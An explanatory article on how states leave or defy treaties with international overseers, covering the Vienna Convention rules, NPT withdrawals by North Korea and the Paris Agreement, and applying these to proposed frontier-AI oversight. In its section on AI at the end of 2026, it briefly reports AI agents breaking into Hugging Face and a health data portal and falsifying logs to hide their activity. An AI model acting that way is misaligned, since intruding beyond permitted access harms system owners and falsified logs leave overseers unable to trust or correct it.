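# Withdrawal Clauses and Compliance with Rulings in International Oversight of Powerful Technologies

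## How states place themselves under an international overseer

International oversight of a dangerous technology rests on treaties, which are written agreements between states under international law. In some treaties, states also accept an overseer, a body that checks or judges whether they keep the agreement. Nuclear energy has had one since 1957 and chemical weapons since 1997. More recently, researchers and some politicians have proposed one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such arrangements share two weaknesses. A state can usually leave the treaty, which lawyers call withdrawal or denunciation, and a state that stays can fail to comply with what the overseer requires.

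### Consent

No legislature or police force has authority over states, so a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Most of the rules for joining and leaving treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in 1969. The Convention had 119 parties in May 2026. The United States is not a party, but it accepts parts of the Convention as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

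A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs the text, mostly to show that it intends to join. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding. Many constitutions require a domestic vote before ratification, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators present must agree. A state that did not sign can accede instead, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying.

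The treaty must also enter into force, often once a set number of states have ratified it. A state is a party if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. A state can sign a treaty years before becoming a party, or sign and never become one. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and is one of fifteen signatories that have not ratified it.

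A treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General and sometimes a government, holds the original text, receives ratifications and notices of withdrawal, and passes them on to the other states. The work is clerical, but it can affect whether a state is able to leave. In 1997 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, and the Secretary-General rejected the notice. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that the Secretary-General believed North Korea could leave only with the consent of all the other parties.

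A state's consent governs how it leaves a treaty as well as how it joins. Helfer defines withdrawal as a unilateral act by which a state ends its own membership. A treaty among many states normally continues for the remaining members, while a treaty between two states ends when either leaves. Negotiators may write whatever exit terms they like, or none, and a state accepts those terms when it ratifies the treaty. If it announces its withdrawal without following them, the announcement has no legal effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it has stopped performing its duties.

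### Inspectors, councils and courts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is the standard example of an inspectorate. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept the agency's safeguards, under which the agency accounts for and inspects nuclear material. The state declares how much material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with plant records, measure and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved it. They then report whether the accounts match, or that they could not see enough to tell, but they cannot close a plant.

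A political council decides how to respond to a bad finding. At the IAEA, this is the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board votes on whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, can call on the state to remedy the breach, and can report it to the UN Security Council. A Security Council decision requires votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The members of both bodies are governments with their own interests, and they may choose not to act on a clear breach. The veto is a problem for AI oversight because the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could each block a Security Council order against itself.

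The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague has fifteen judges, who decide disputes between states by applying the law and publish their reasons. The Court can judge a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, which is a separate step from joining the UN. A state can accept jurisdiction through a clause in the treaty in dispute, a standing declaration, or an agreement for a single case. It can often withdraw this acceptance later and still remain a party to the treaty that the Court was applying.

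Only some of what these bodies issue is binding, meaning that ignoring it is itself a breach of international law. An ICJ judgment binds only the states in the case. UN members have also promised, in the UN Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A recommendation creates no such duty, whatever its political weight, and most UN General Assembly resolutions on matters other than the UN's internal affairs are recommendations. The ICJ also gives advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies and do not bind states as judgments do. A Security Council resolution is normally meant to bind states when it "decides" something, but not when it "recommends" something.

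Iran's case in 2006 involved most of these procedures. IAEA inspectors had documented nuclear work that Iran had not declared. In February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and it called on Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, a step Iran treated as voluntary. In July the Security Council made the suspension mandatory. Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but kept enriching uranium, and in December the Council imposed sanctions.

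### Leaving and disobeying

Iran in 2006 disobeyed without leaving. An invented case from AI makes it easier to set the two failures side by side.

Suppose a treaty sets a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model. The treaty creates an agency with inspectors and a council whose orders are binding. The treaty's withdrawal clause, the article that says how a party may leave, requires six months' notice. On 1 March, inspectors find that an ongoing training run by a company in country A has already exceeded the cap. On 10 March, the council orders country A to halt the run within a week.

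If country A chooses exit, its foreign ministry notifies the depositary of its withdrawal on 12 March. Country A remains a party until the notice period ends on 12 September, so the order still binds it and inspectors may still enter the data centre. If the government has the run halted on time and lets the company restart it only on 13 September, it has probably done nothing unlawful. The other parties can then no longer inspect the data centre, but they have had six months' notice and the treaty still holds among them. If the government gives notice but lets the run continue through the spring, it breaches the order while still a party. It would still answer for that breach after leaving, because duties that arose while it was a party are surviving obligations.

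Country A can disobey an order to halt a training run without giving notice of withdrawal from the treaty. It might claim that the inspectors miscounted, and refuse outright. It might comply only on paper, with the company stopping the run at the inspected site and continuing it at an undeclared one. Or the government might want to obey but be unable to. The treaty binds country A and not the company, so the order has to take effect through country A's own law, which lawyers call domestic implementation. If no statute lets a minister stop a training run, the company can ignore the minister or go to court. The run may finish before the judges rule, and a halt would then achieve very little because the model would already exist.

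The United States is among the governments that lack this power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, was still in committee in late November 2026. It would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. By that description, a new model still in training seems to fall outside the bill because it has earned nothing. Even if Congress passed the bill, the US government would need another legal basis to carry out the invented order.

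Withdrawal and noncompliance also respond to different remedies. A longer notice period slows a state that wants to leave but has no effect on one that remains in the treaty and delays compliance. Fines or the loss of voting rights put pressure on a state inside the treaty, though severe penalties may give it a reason to leave. The other parties can see a withdrawal because it is public and has a date, but a breach can remain hidden or disputed for as long as a training run lasts.

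### AI oversight at the end of 2026

No treaty in force gives an international body the power described in the invented example, and the treaties that would do so are still drafts. The technology has meanwhile advanced quickly. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press describes frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. In one case, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Agents are AI systems that act over many steps without a person directing each one. These agents ran on OpenAI models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

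The main American response so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" (SI) being the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page text asks each company to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
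- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A signatory could apparently choose its own examiner, and could leave without breaking any law.

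The White House has since pressed the companies on one of these points. Its SI Force set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The accord sets no penalty for missing the date, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that did. Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals for frontier AI law in Congress, including one that is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The Associated Press sees this as an opportunity for legislation, but a difficult one, because Trump prefers that the industry police itself.

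Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold a dialogue on AI between the United States and China. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same wording under a different name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither account mentions a limit on training, a right of inspection or a body to settle disputes. Either government could end the dialogue by not attending, and the dialogue imposes no orders that either would have to obey.

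Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For the incident channel, both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

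Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) gives a looser Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An overseer would have trouble judging compliance with a promise that the two sides describe so differently. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

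The AI Act gives the European Union binding powers over companies that supply general-purpose models to its market. Those powers do not allow the EU to order the American or Chinese government to halt a training run.

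## Withdrawal clauses and the rules when a treaty has none

In the hypothetical case, Country A could leave lawfully because its treaty had a withdrawal clause and it waited out the six-month notice period. Some real clauses require more than this and some require less, and a number of treaties have no withdrawal clause. The law of treaties has rules for withdrawal both with and without a clause.

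### What counts as withdrawal

Withdrawal ends one state's membership in a treaty, while termination ends the treaty for every party. A treaty among many states may remain in force even after several states withdraw. Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty does not terminate just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

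A few treaties set a minimum number of parties. The 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than six. Helfer also points to treaties such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until certain named states have joined. A leading commentary on the Vienna Convention assumes that such a treaty would end if one of those states joined and later left. An AI treaty that required American and Chinese ratification to enter into force would raise the question of whether it would end if either country withdrew.

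Suspension pauses a state's duties under a treaty without ending its membership, and the state must not do anything that would obstruct a restart. A fixed-term treaty can also end without any state acting, if it is not renewed. Both happened with New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, but remained a party. The two governments could extend the ten-year term by at most five years, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without either of them giving notice of withdrawal.

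A state may also stop performing a treaty because another party has broken it, but the state must then show that the breach happened and was serious. A state that uses a withdrawal clause usually doesn't have to show anything.

### The Vienna Convention's general rules

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty by following the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The second route exists even where the treaty has no withdrawal clause, but any one party can block it by refusing. Either way, Article 44 requires the state to leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other parties allow partial withdrawal. Without that permission, it cannot, for example, drop the inspections and keep the trade benefits.

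Article 60 applies only to a material breach, which means rejecting the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow or violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end a multilateral treaty, either with the offender alone or among everyone. A state acting alone can only suspend. It may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender if the breach especially affects it. It may suspend its duties towards all the parties only if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's breach radically changes the position of every other. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, because a state that has given up a weapon is exposed to any party that secretly keeps one. A compute cap would probably qualify for the same reason. If country A let a training run exceed the cap, country B might lawfully suspend its own observance, and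 the cap could then break down without anyone withdrawing.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A state cannot invoke it to leave a boundary treaty, or when its own breach caused the change. Courts have applied the rule narrowly. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited political upheaval, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge, among other changes. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty because the technology had advanced would face a similar difficulty, since anyone negotiating such a treaty today expects rapid advances.

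Invoking either ground is also slow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can request a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from further performance but does not affect rights, duties or legal situations that the treaty already created. Article 43 adds that the state must still meet any obligations it has under international law independently of the treaty, for instance under customary law. Helfer sees these rules as a deterrent because they prevent a state from announcing its exit and immediately breaking the treaty. Negotiators can also make some obligations continue after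 withdrawal. Many investment treaties protect investments made before the treaty's end for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. An AI treaty could in principle require a state that withdraws to keep allowing inspections of models that a company trained while the state was a party.

Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

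Article 56 is the hardest rule to apply. If a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state that may leave must give at least twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise between the views of two British jurists who, one after the other, drafted the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention.

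In a 1957 report, Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that a treaty without a withdrawal clause would last indefinitely and end only by agreement of all the parties. He allowed exceptions where the text implied a right to leave, and for kinds of treaty that by their nature allow withdrawal, such as alliances and trade treaties.

His successor, Humphrey Waldock, thought that this put the presumption the wrong way round for much of modern practice. In a 1963 report that the United Nations published, he called the presumption against exit "at most, a residuary rule". States wrote exit terms into some kinds of treaty so regularly, he argued, that a missing clause there was probably an oversight. Of more than 200 treaties on arbitration and other peaceful settlement of disputes, for example, very few had no provision on duration or termination. He therefore sorted treaties by type:

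| Waldock's proposal | Kinds of treaty |
|---|---|
| A state may leave on notice | Trade; alliances and military cooperation; technical cooperation; arbitration, conciliation and judicial settlement; founding treaties of international organisations |
| The treaty continues indefinitely | Boundaries and transfers of territory; special regimes for an area or waterway; peace, disarmament and the maintenance of peace; final settlement of a dispute; codification or development of general international law |
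| Presumption against exit | Everything else |

Waldock presumed that states intended the treaties in the second row to be permanent. Under his scheme, a state could not have withdrawn from a disarmament treaty merely because it lacked a withdrawal clause.

The commission's members received the proposal badly. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 689th meeting* (1963), Waldock explained that he had at first been reluctant to allow much denunciation, but that state practice had changed his mind. Erik Castrén of Finland drew the opposite conclusion from the same practice. He said that if states usually write an exit clause when they want one, its absence means that they chose to exclude exit. Alfred Verdross of Austria thought the draft would destroy the principle that states must keep their treaties. Radhabinod Pal of India, one of the few who supported Waldock, argued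 that governments sometimes put practical needs above legal duty, and that it was better to "keep the front door open a little" than to have them slip out by the back.

Waldock's own report contained evidence for Castrén's reading. The 1958 Geneva conference on the law of the sea deliberately left exit clauses out of two conventions, voting them down by 32 to 12 for one and by 25 to 6 for the other, though with many abstentions.

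Castrén also objected that Waldock's categories overlapped. A lawful alliance must be defensive, so its purpose is to maintain peace, which put alliances both among the treaties a state could leave and among those it could not. An AI oversight treaty would be even harder to classify. It might limit a dangerous capability, like the disarmament treaties on Waldock's list of those a state could not leave, while also founding an international organisation and arranging technical cooperation, like treaties on his list of those it could.

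The final Article 56 dropped the lists and kept the two general tests, intention and nature. The British delegate who introduced the test of a treaty's nature said it was meant for treaties that were "intrinsically temporary in character". A state can therefore still argue for Waldock's view of disarmament treaties, but the Convention does not make it a rule.

State practice since then has not settled much. When Senegal renounced two of the Geneva sea conventions in 1971, the United Kingdom refused to accept that it could. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states had earlier left the World Health Organization, although neither body's founding treaty has a withdrawal clause. All ten states later returned. Helfer reports that such states agreed to have their absence described as a pause in participation and paid part of the dues for the years they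 missed.

### North Korea and the rights covenant

North Korea's rejected notice of withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the clearest test of Article 56, because the covenant has no exit clause. On 21 August 1997, a UN human rights sub-commission adopted a resolution criticising North Korea's record and its late reports under the covenant. Two days later, the foreign minister wrote to the Secretary-General that North Korea was withdrawing. He called this an act of self-defence that no international rule or procedure could restrict.

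The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) reproduces the correspondence, including the legal analysis that the UN sent back in September. UN lawyers first had to explain why the Vienna Convention mattered at all, since North Korea was not a party to it and the covenant is older. They relied on it as a statement of customary law, and then went through the possible exits:

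- **Intention.** The covenant lets a state withdraw its acceptance of one complaints procedure. The covenant's Optional Protocol, which the same negotiators wrote at the same time, has an exit clause, and so does the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. The lawyers concluded that the negotiators had left the clause out of the covenant on purpose.
- **Nature.** The covenant expresses universal values and belongs to one of the groups of treaties that Waldock had thought permanent.
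- **Changed circumstances.** North Korea had not claimed any. A critical resolution from a body that the covenant did not create had not altered North Korea's duties under it.
- **Consent.** North Korea could leave if every other party agreed.

The lawyers also noted that nobody seemed to have raised withdrawal in the long debates over the covenant. This weakens the first argument, because it suggests that the omission may not have been deliberate. The comparison with the Optional Protocol is still strong evidence that it was, because it is hard to believe that the negotiators remembered withdrawal for one text and forgot it for the other.

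The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, went further in *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997). It reasoned partly that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a government cannot take them away by leaving. The committee concluded that international law does not permit withdrawal from it, and did not mention an exception for unanimous consent. The missing exception had no practical effect, because Denmark, for one, told the Secretary-General that it did not consent.

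North Korea replied in October that it had no difficulty with the covenant itself and wanted the resolution declared void. In November it confirmed its withdrawal. It failed to have the resolution voided or to leave the covenant, and it resumed reporting around the turn of the decade. Its delegation took part in the committee's examination of its record in 2001.

Refusing the withdrawal preserved North Korea's legal duties and the committee's right to review it, but could not make the government submit a report or allow a visit. According to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea’s Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021), North Korea had not dealt with the committee since 2002, its next report had been overdue since January 2004, and it had never formally taken back its withdrawal notice. 38 North concluded that the government effectively no longer considered itself a party.

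### What exit clauses require

Most treaties include a withdrawal clause, which avoids this argument. Helfer finds that the most common kind requires only notice, usually six or twelve months, and that most clauses do not require a party to give reasons. Some treaties bar withdrawal for an initial period, or allow it only at fixed intervals or on a particular occasion. Arms control treaties often have an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The table compares the clauses of seven treaties.

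| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Who receives it | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article X | Extraordinary events | 3 months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Notice must describe the events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XIII | Extraordinary events | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Notice must describe the events |
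| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | Extraordinary events | 90 days | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Notice must describe the events; duties under other rules of international law, notably the 1925 Geneva Protocol, continue |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force), Article IX | Extraordinary events | 6 months | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Notice must describe the events |
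| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | Extraordinary events | 12 months | Depositary | Notice must describe the events; a state in an armed conflict when the period ends stays bound until it is no longer in one |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015), Article 28 | None needed | 1 year | Depositary | No notice during a party's first three years; leaving the 1992 UN climate convention also ends membership |
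| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), Article 127 | None needed | 1 year | UN Secretary-General | Earlier debts remain, as does the duty to cooperate in cases already begun |

The five weapons treaties demand a grave reason for withdrawal, which makes them look stricter, but each lets the departing state decide whether that reason exists. None requires approval from the other parties or the Security Council. The statement of events gives other governments something to answer, and sending it to the Security Council may prompt a debate. North Korea later used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause to announce its withdrawal.

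In some ways, the two treaties that let a state withdraw without giving a reason bind it for longer. A party can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in three months, while leaving the Rome Statute takes a year. The nuclear prohibition treaty has the most restrictive withdrawal clause of the weapons treaties in the table, since a state cannot complete its withdrawal while it is at war, when it might most want to. The 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims have a similar rule. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty, so the clause has never bound the states with the most reason to object to it.

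Withdrawal clauses are common outside arms control too. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a sample of international agreements. Escape clauses, which let a state set aside some of its duties in difficult circumstances while it remains a party, appeared in 19 percent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had neither kind of clause and no limit on their duration.

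The share of treaties with an exit clause depends on the sample. An earlier study by Koremenos and Allison Nau, which Helfer cites, found exit clauses in 60 percent of 142 agreements. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most treaties in that study were between two states, so the sample is a poor guide to large weapons treaties. All five of those in the table have an exit clause.

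### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The first American exit from the Paris Agreement shows how long a withdrawal clause can delay a departure. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement had entered into force for the country on 4 November 2016, so the three-year bar on giving notice lasted until 4 November 2019. The government gave notice that day, and after the one-year notice period the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, 41 months after the announcement and one day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

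The clause was better at keeping the United States in the agreement than at keeping it compliant. Trump said in his 2017 announcement that the country would stop carrying out the agreement immediately. The agreement lets each party set its own emissions target and has no penalty for missing it, so the other parties could enforce little during the wait. They could have enforced more during those 41 months under a treaty with inspectors and binding orders.

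The United States could have left the Paris Agreement sooner by withdrawing from the 1992 climate convention, to which the agreement is attached. The convention has its own three-year bar on withdrawal, but that had expired long before, leaving only a one-year notice period. If Trump had given notice in June 2017, the United States would have been out of both treaties by June 2018. Negotiators who write a long delay into one treaty therefore need to check the withdrawal terms of any treaty to which it is attached.

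The three-year bar applies only once after each entry. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, it had already expired for the membership that began in 2021. The government gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect exactly a year later.

### Who inside a state may decide

Under international law, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can speak for the state, so a notice of withdrawal from one of them normally counts, and other governments do not have to ask whether it complied with the sender's constitution. Domestic law can be much less clear about who may decide to withdraw. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions have provisions on leaving or ending treaties, and all but four of those 43 require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. About a dozen countries have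 rules in statutes or regulations. Elsewhere the executive has usually acted alone, although some courts and scholars argue that leaving a treaty should require the legislature's approval if joining it did.

After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, British ministers planned to give notice of withdrawal without an act of Parliament. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *Miller* that they could not, because leaving would remove a source of domestic law and rights that Parliament had created by statute. Parliament then passed a short act authorising notice, and the prime minister gave it on 29 March.

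South Africa's government notified the UN on 19 October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC). On 22 February 2017, the High Court held in *Democratic Alliance* that the notice was unconstitutional because Parliament had not approved it first, and ordered the government to revoke it. The government obeyed, and because the one-year notice period was still running, South Africa never ceased to be a party. Helfer notes that if the government had refused, South Africa would have left the ICC under international law in October 2017, while the statute that applied the treaty at home remained in force.

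American presidents have more freedom. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge without deciding whether he had the power to do so. Helfer thinks it plausible that a president can leave an agreement that a president joined without Congress, as happened with the Paris Agreement. But a president cannot normally repeal a statute that Congress passed to carry out a treaty, so a law authorising an official to halt a training run could stay in force after the United States left the treaty.

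Courts can do little if the notice period is short. The South African judgment came 126 days after the notice. Under a three-month notice period like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, the withdrawal would already have taken effect, and South Africa would have had to apply to rejoin.

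## Leaving arms treaties on grounds of supreme interests

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has the widest system of international inspection, requires three months' notice of withdrawal, less time than most courts would need to rule. It allows five of its parties to keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to have them. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, which it did twice. Iran spent much of 2026 debating whether to withdraw.

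### The wording of Article X

The exit clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the first paragraph of Article X. Its drafters took most of the wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They added that a leaving state must also notify the UN Security Council and describe the events behind its decision.

The first sentence gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", so a state needs nobody's permission. It may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Lawyers call this kind of condition self-judging.

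Two phrases limit which events a state can cite as grounds for withdrawal. The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which is nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. A neighbour's nuclear test would qualify, but a trade embargo or a critical report on human rights would not. The events must also "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests, which suggests that they have already happened and that they affect national security or survival. The treaty doesn't define either phrase.

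The second sentence of Article X requires three months' notice. The third requires the notice to state the events that the withdrawing state "regards as" having jeopardized its interests, so the test is again the state's own view. A notice with no explanation would fall short of Article X, but a poor explanation would probably be enough.

The treaty does not state the purpose of the three months' notice, but the duty to inform the Security Council strongly suggests that it is meant to give the Council time to respond. The Council can question the state, support negotiations or impose measures while inspectors keep working. The value of this period depends on the state's breakout time, which is the time it needs to obtain the capability that a limit was meant to prevent after it stops observing that limit. A state that already holds uranium close to weapons grade may need less than three months.

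### Whether anyone may reject the reasons

No institution has the power to rule on a state's explanation for withdrawing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, so the Court would need some other basis for jurisdiction.

Other governments can still argue that a withdrawal notice is invalid. States must perform treaties in good faith, and a government that invented an event, or cited one unrelated to nuclear matters, would not be using Article X honestly. On this view, the notice has no effect and the state remains a party. The other parties can refuse to recognise the exit, but their opinion does not bind the state, which can still maintain that it has left.

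More practically, the Security Council can decide that the withdrawal threatens international peace, without judging whether the state's reasons were good enough, and order the state to keep following the treaty's rules. UN members must obey such an order even where another treaty gives them a right to do otherwise. But any of the five permanent members can veto the order, so a state with an ally among them may never receive it.

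### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a bomb fuel, in a single operation. IAEA laboratories analysed samples and found signs of several operations, so North Korea could have had more plutonium than it declared. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation. The Board of Governors backed the request on 25 February 1993.

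North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the IAEA of bias for demanding access to sites that North Korea called military. On 1 April the treaty's three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, publicly questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council the same day. On 11 May, 60 days into the roughly 90-day notice period, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but did not order it to stay in the treaty.

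Meanwhile, American diplomats negotiated with North Korea in New York. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea said it was suspending the move for as long as it considered necessary. Neither Article X nor the Vienna Convention provides for suspending a notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed a special status, partly inside the treaty and partly outside, and used it to restrict inspections. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it promised to remain a party to the treaty and freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

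That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since by its count only one day of the 1993 notice period remained.

North Korea's claim that it needed to give only one more day's notice is weak. If it had in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it had to start again with three full months. Allowing a state to keep a nearly expired notice for a decade would also defeat the purpose of the warning, because the other parties would have a single day to respond. However, this objection only changes the withdrawal date to 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement of 10 January. The Security Council discussed the matter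 on 9 April and took no action.

Anyone who holds that North Korea never left therefore has to argue on other grounds, such as that its reasons were inadequate or that it was already in breach of safeguards. The parties have never settled whether it is still a member, so counts of the membership vary between 190 and 191. At their review meetings, successive chairs have kept North Korea's nameplate themselves so that nobody has to decide whether to display it. A formal decision would be awkward either way, since the parties would have to accept the withdrawal or admit that a member has tested nuclear weapons.

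North Korea said in January 2003 that its nuclear work would be peaceful at that stage. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council also legally required North Korea to follow the treaty's obligations for parties and its earlier safeguards agreement. Whether North Korea was still a party then mattered much less in law, because it owed the same duties under the UN Charter. It has not fulfilled them, and it has tested five more weapons.

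### Why safeguards end with membership

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on a state's territory. Under the IAEA's standard text, from the early 1970s, the agreement stays in force as long as the state is a party to the treaty. If the state leaves, the inspectors lose their right of entry and the state no longer has a duty to report. A government can therefore escape both the ban on weapons and the inspections with one notice of withdrawal.

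An older type of IAEA safeguards agreement covers a particular reactor or batch of fuel for as long as it remains in use, whatever treaties the state belongs to. India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have accepted safeguards of this type on some of their facilities.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in *The New York Times* in February 2004 that a withdrawal should at least trigger an automatic review by the Security Council. European governments put more detailed proposals to the treaty's 2005 review conference, and others have added to them since. The main ones are:

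- A state that leaves should remain answerable for breaches it committed as a party.
- It should return or dismantle nuclear equipment and material that it acquired as a member, or at least keep them under safeguards.
- The Security Council should agree in advance on what it will do. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed a standing binding resolution, under which a state that had breached its safeguards agreement and then gave notice would have to keep inspections going.

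The Security Council adopted a mild version of these ideas in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back what they had supplied, and urged them to require that safeguards continue on those goods. Exporters can write such terms into their contracts without amending the treaty.

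The proposal to hold states responsible for breaches committed before withdrawal is the least controversial, mainly because it restates Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. Its practical value is limited, because once a state leaves, inspectors lose the access they need to prove a breach.

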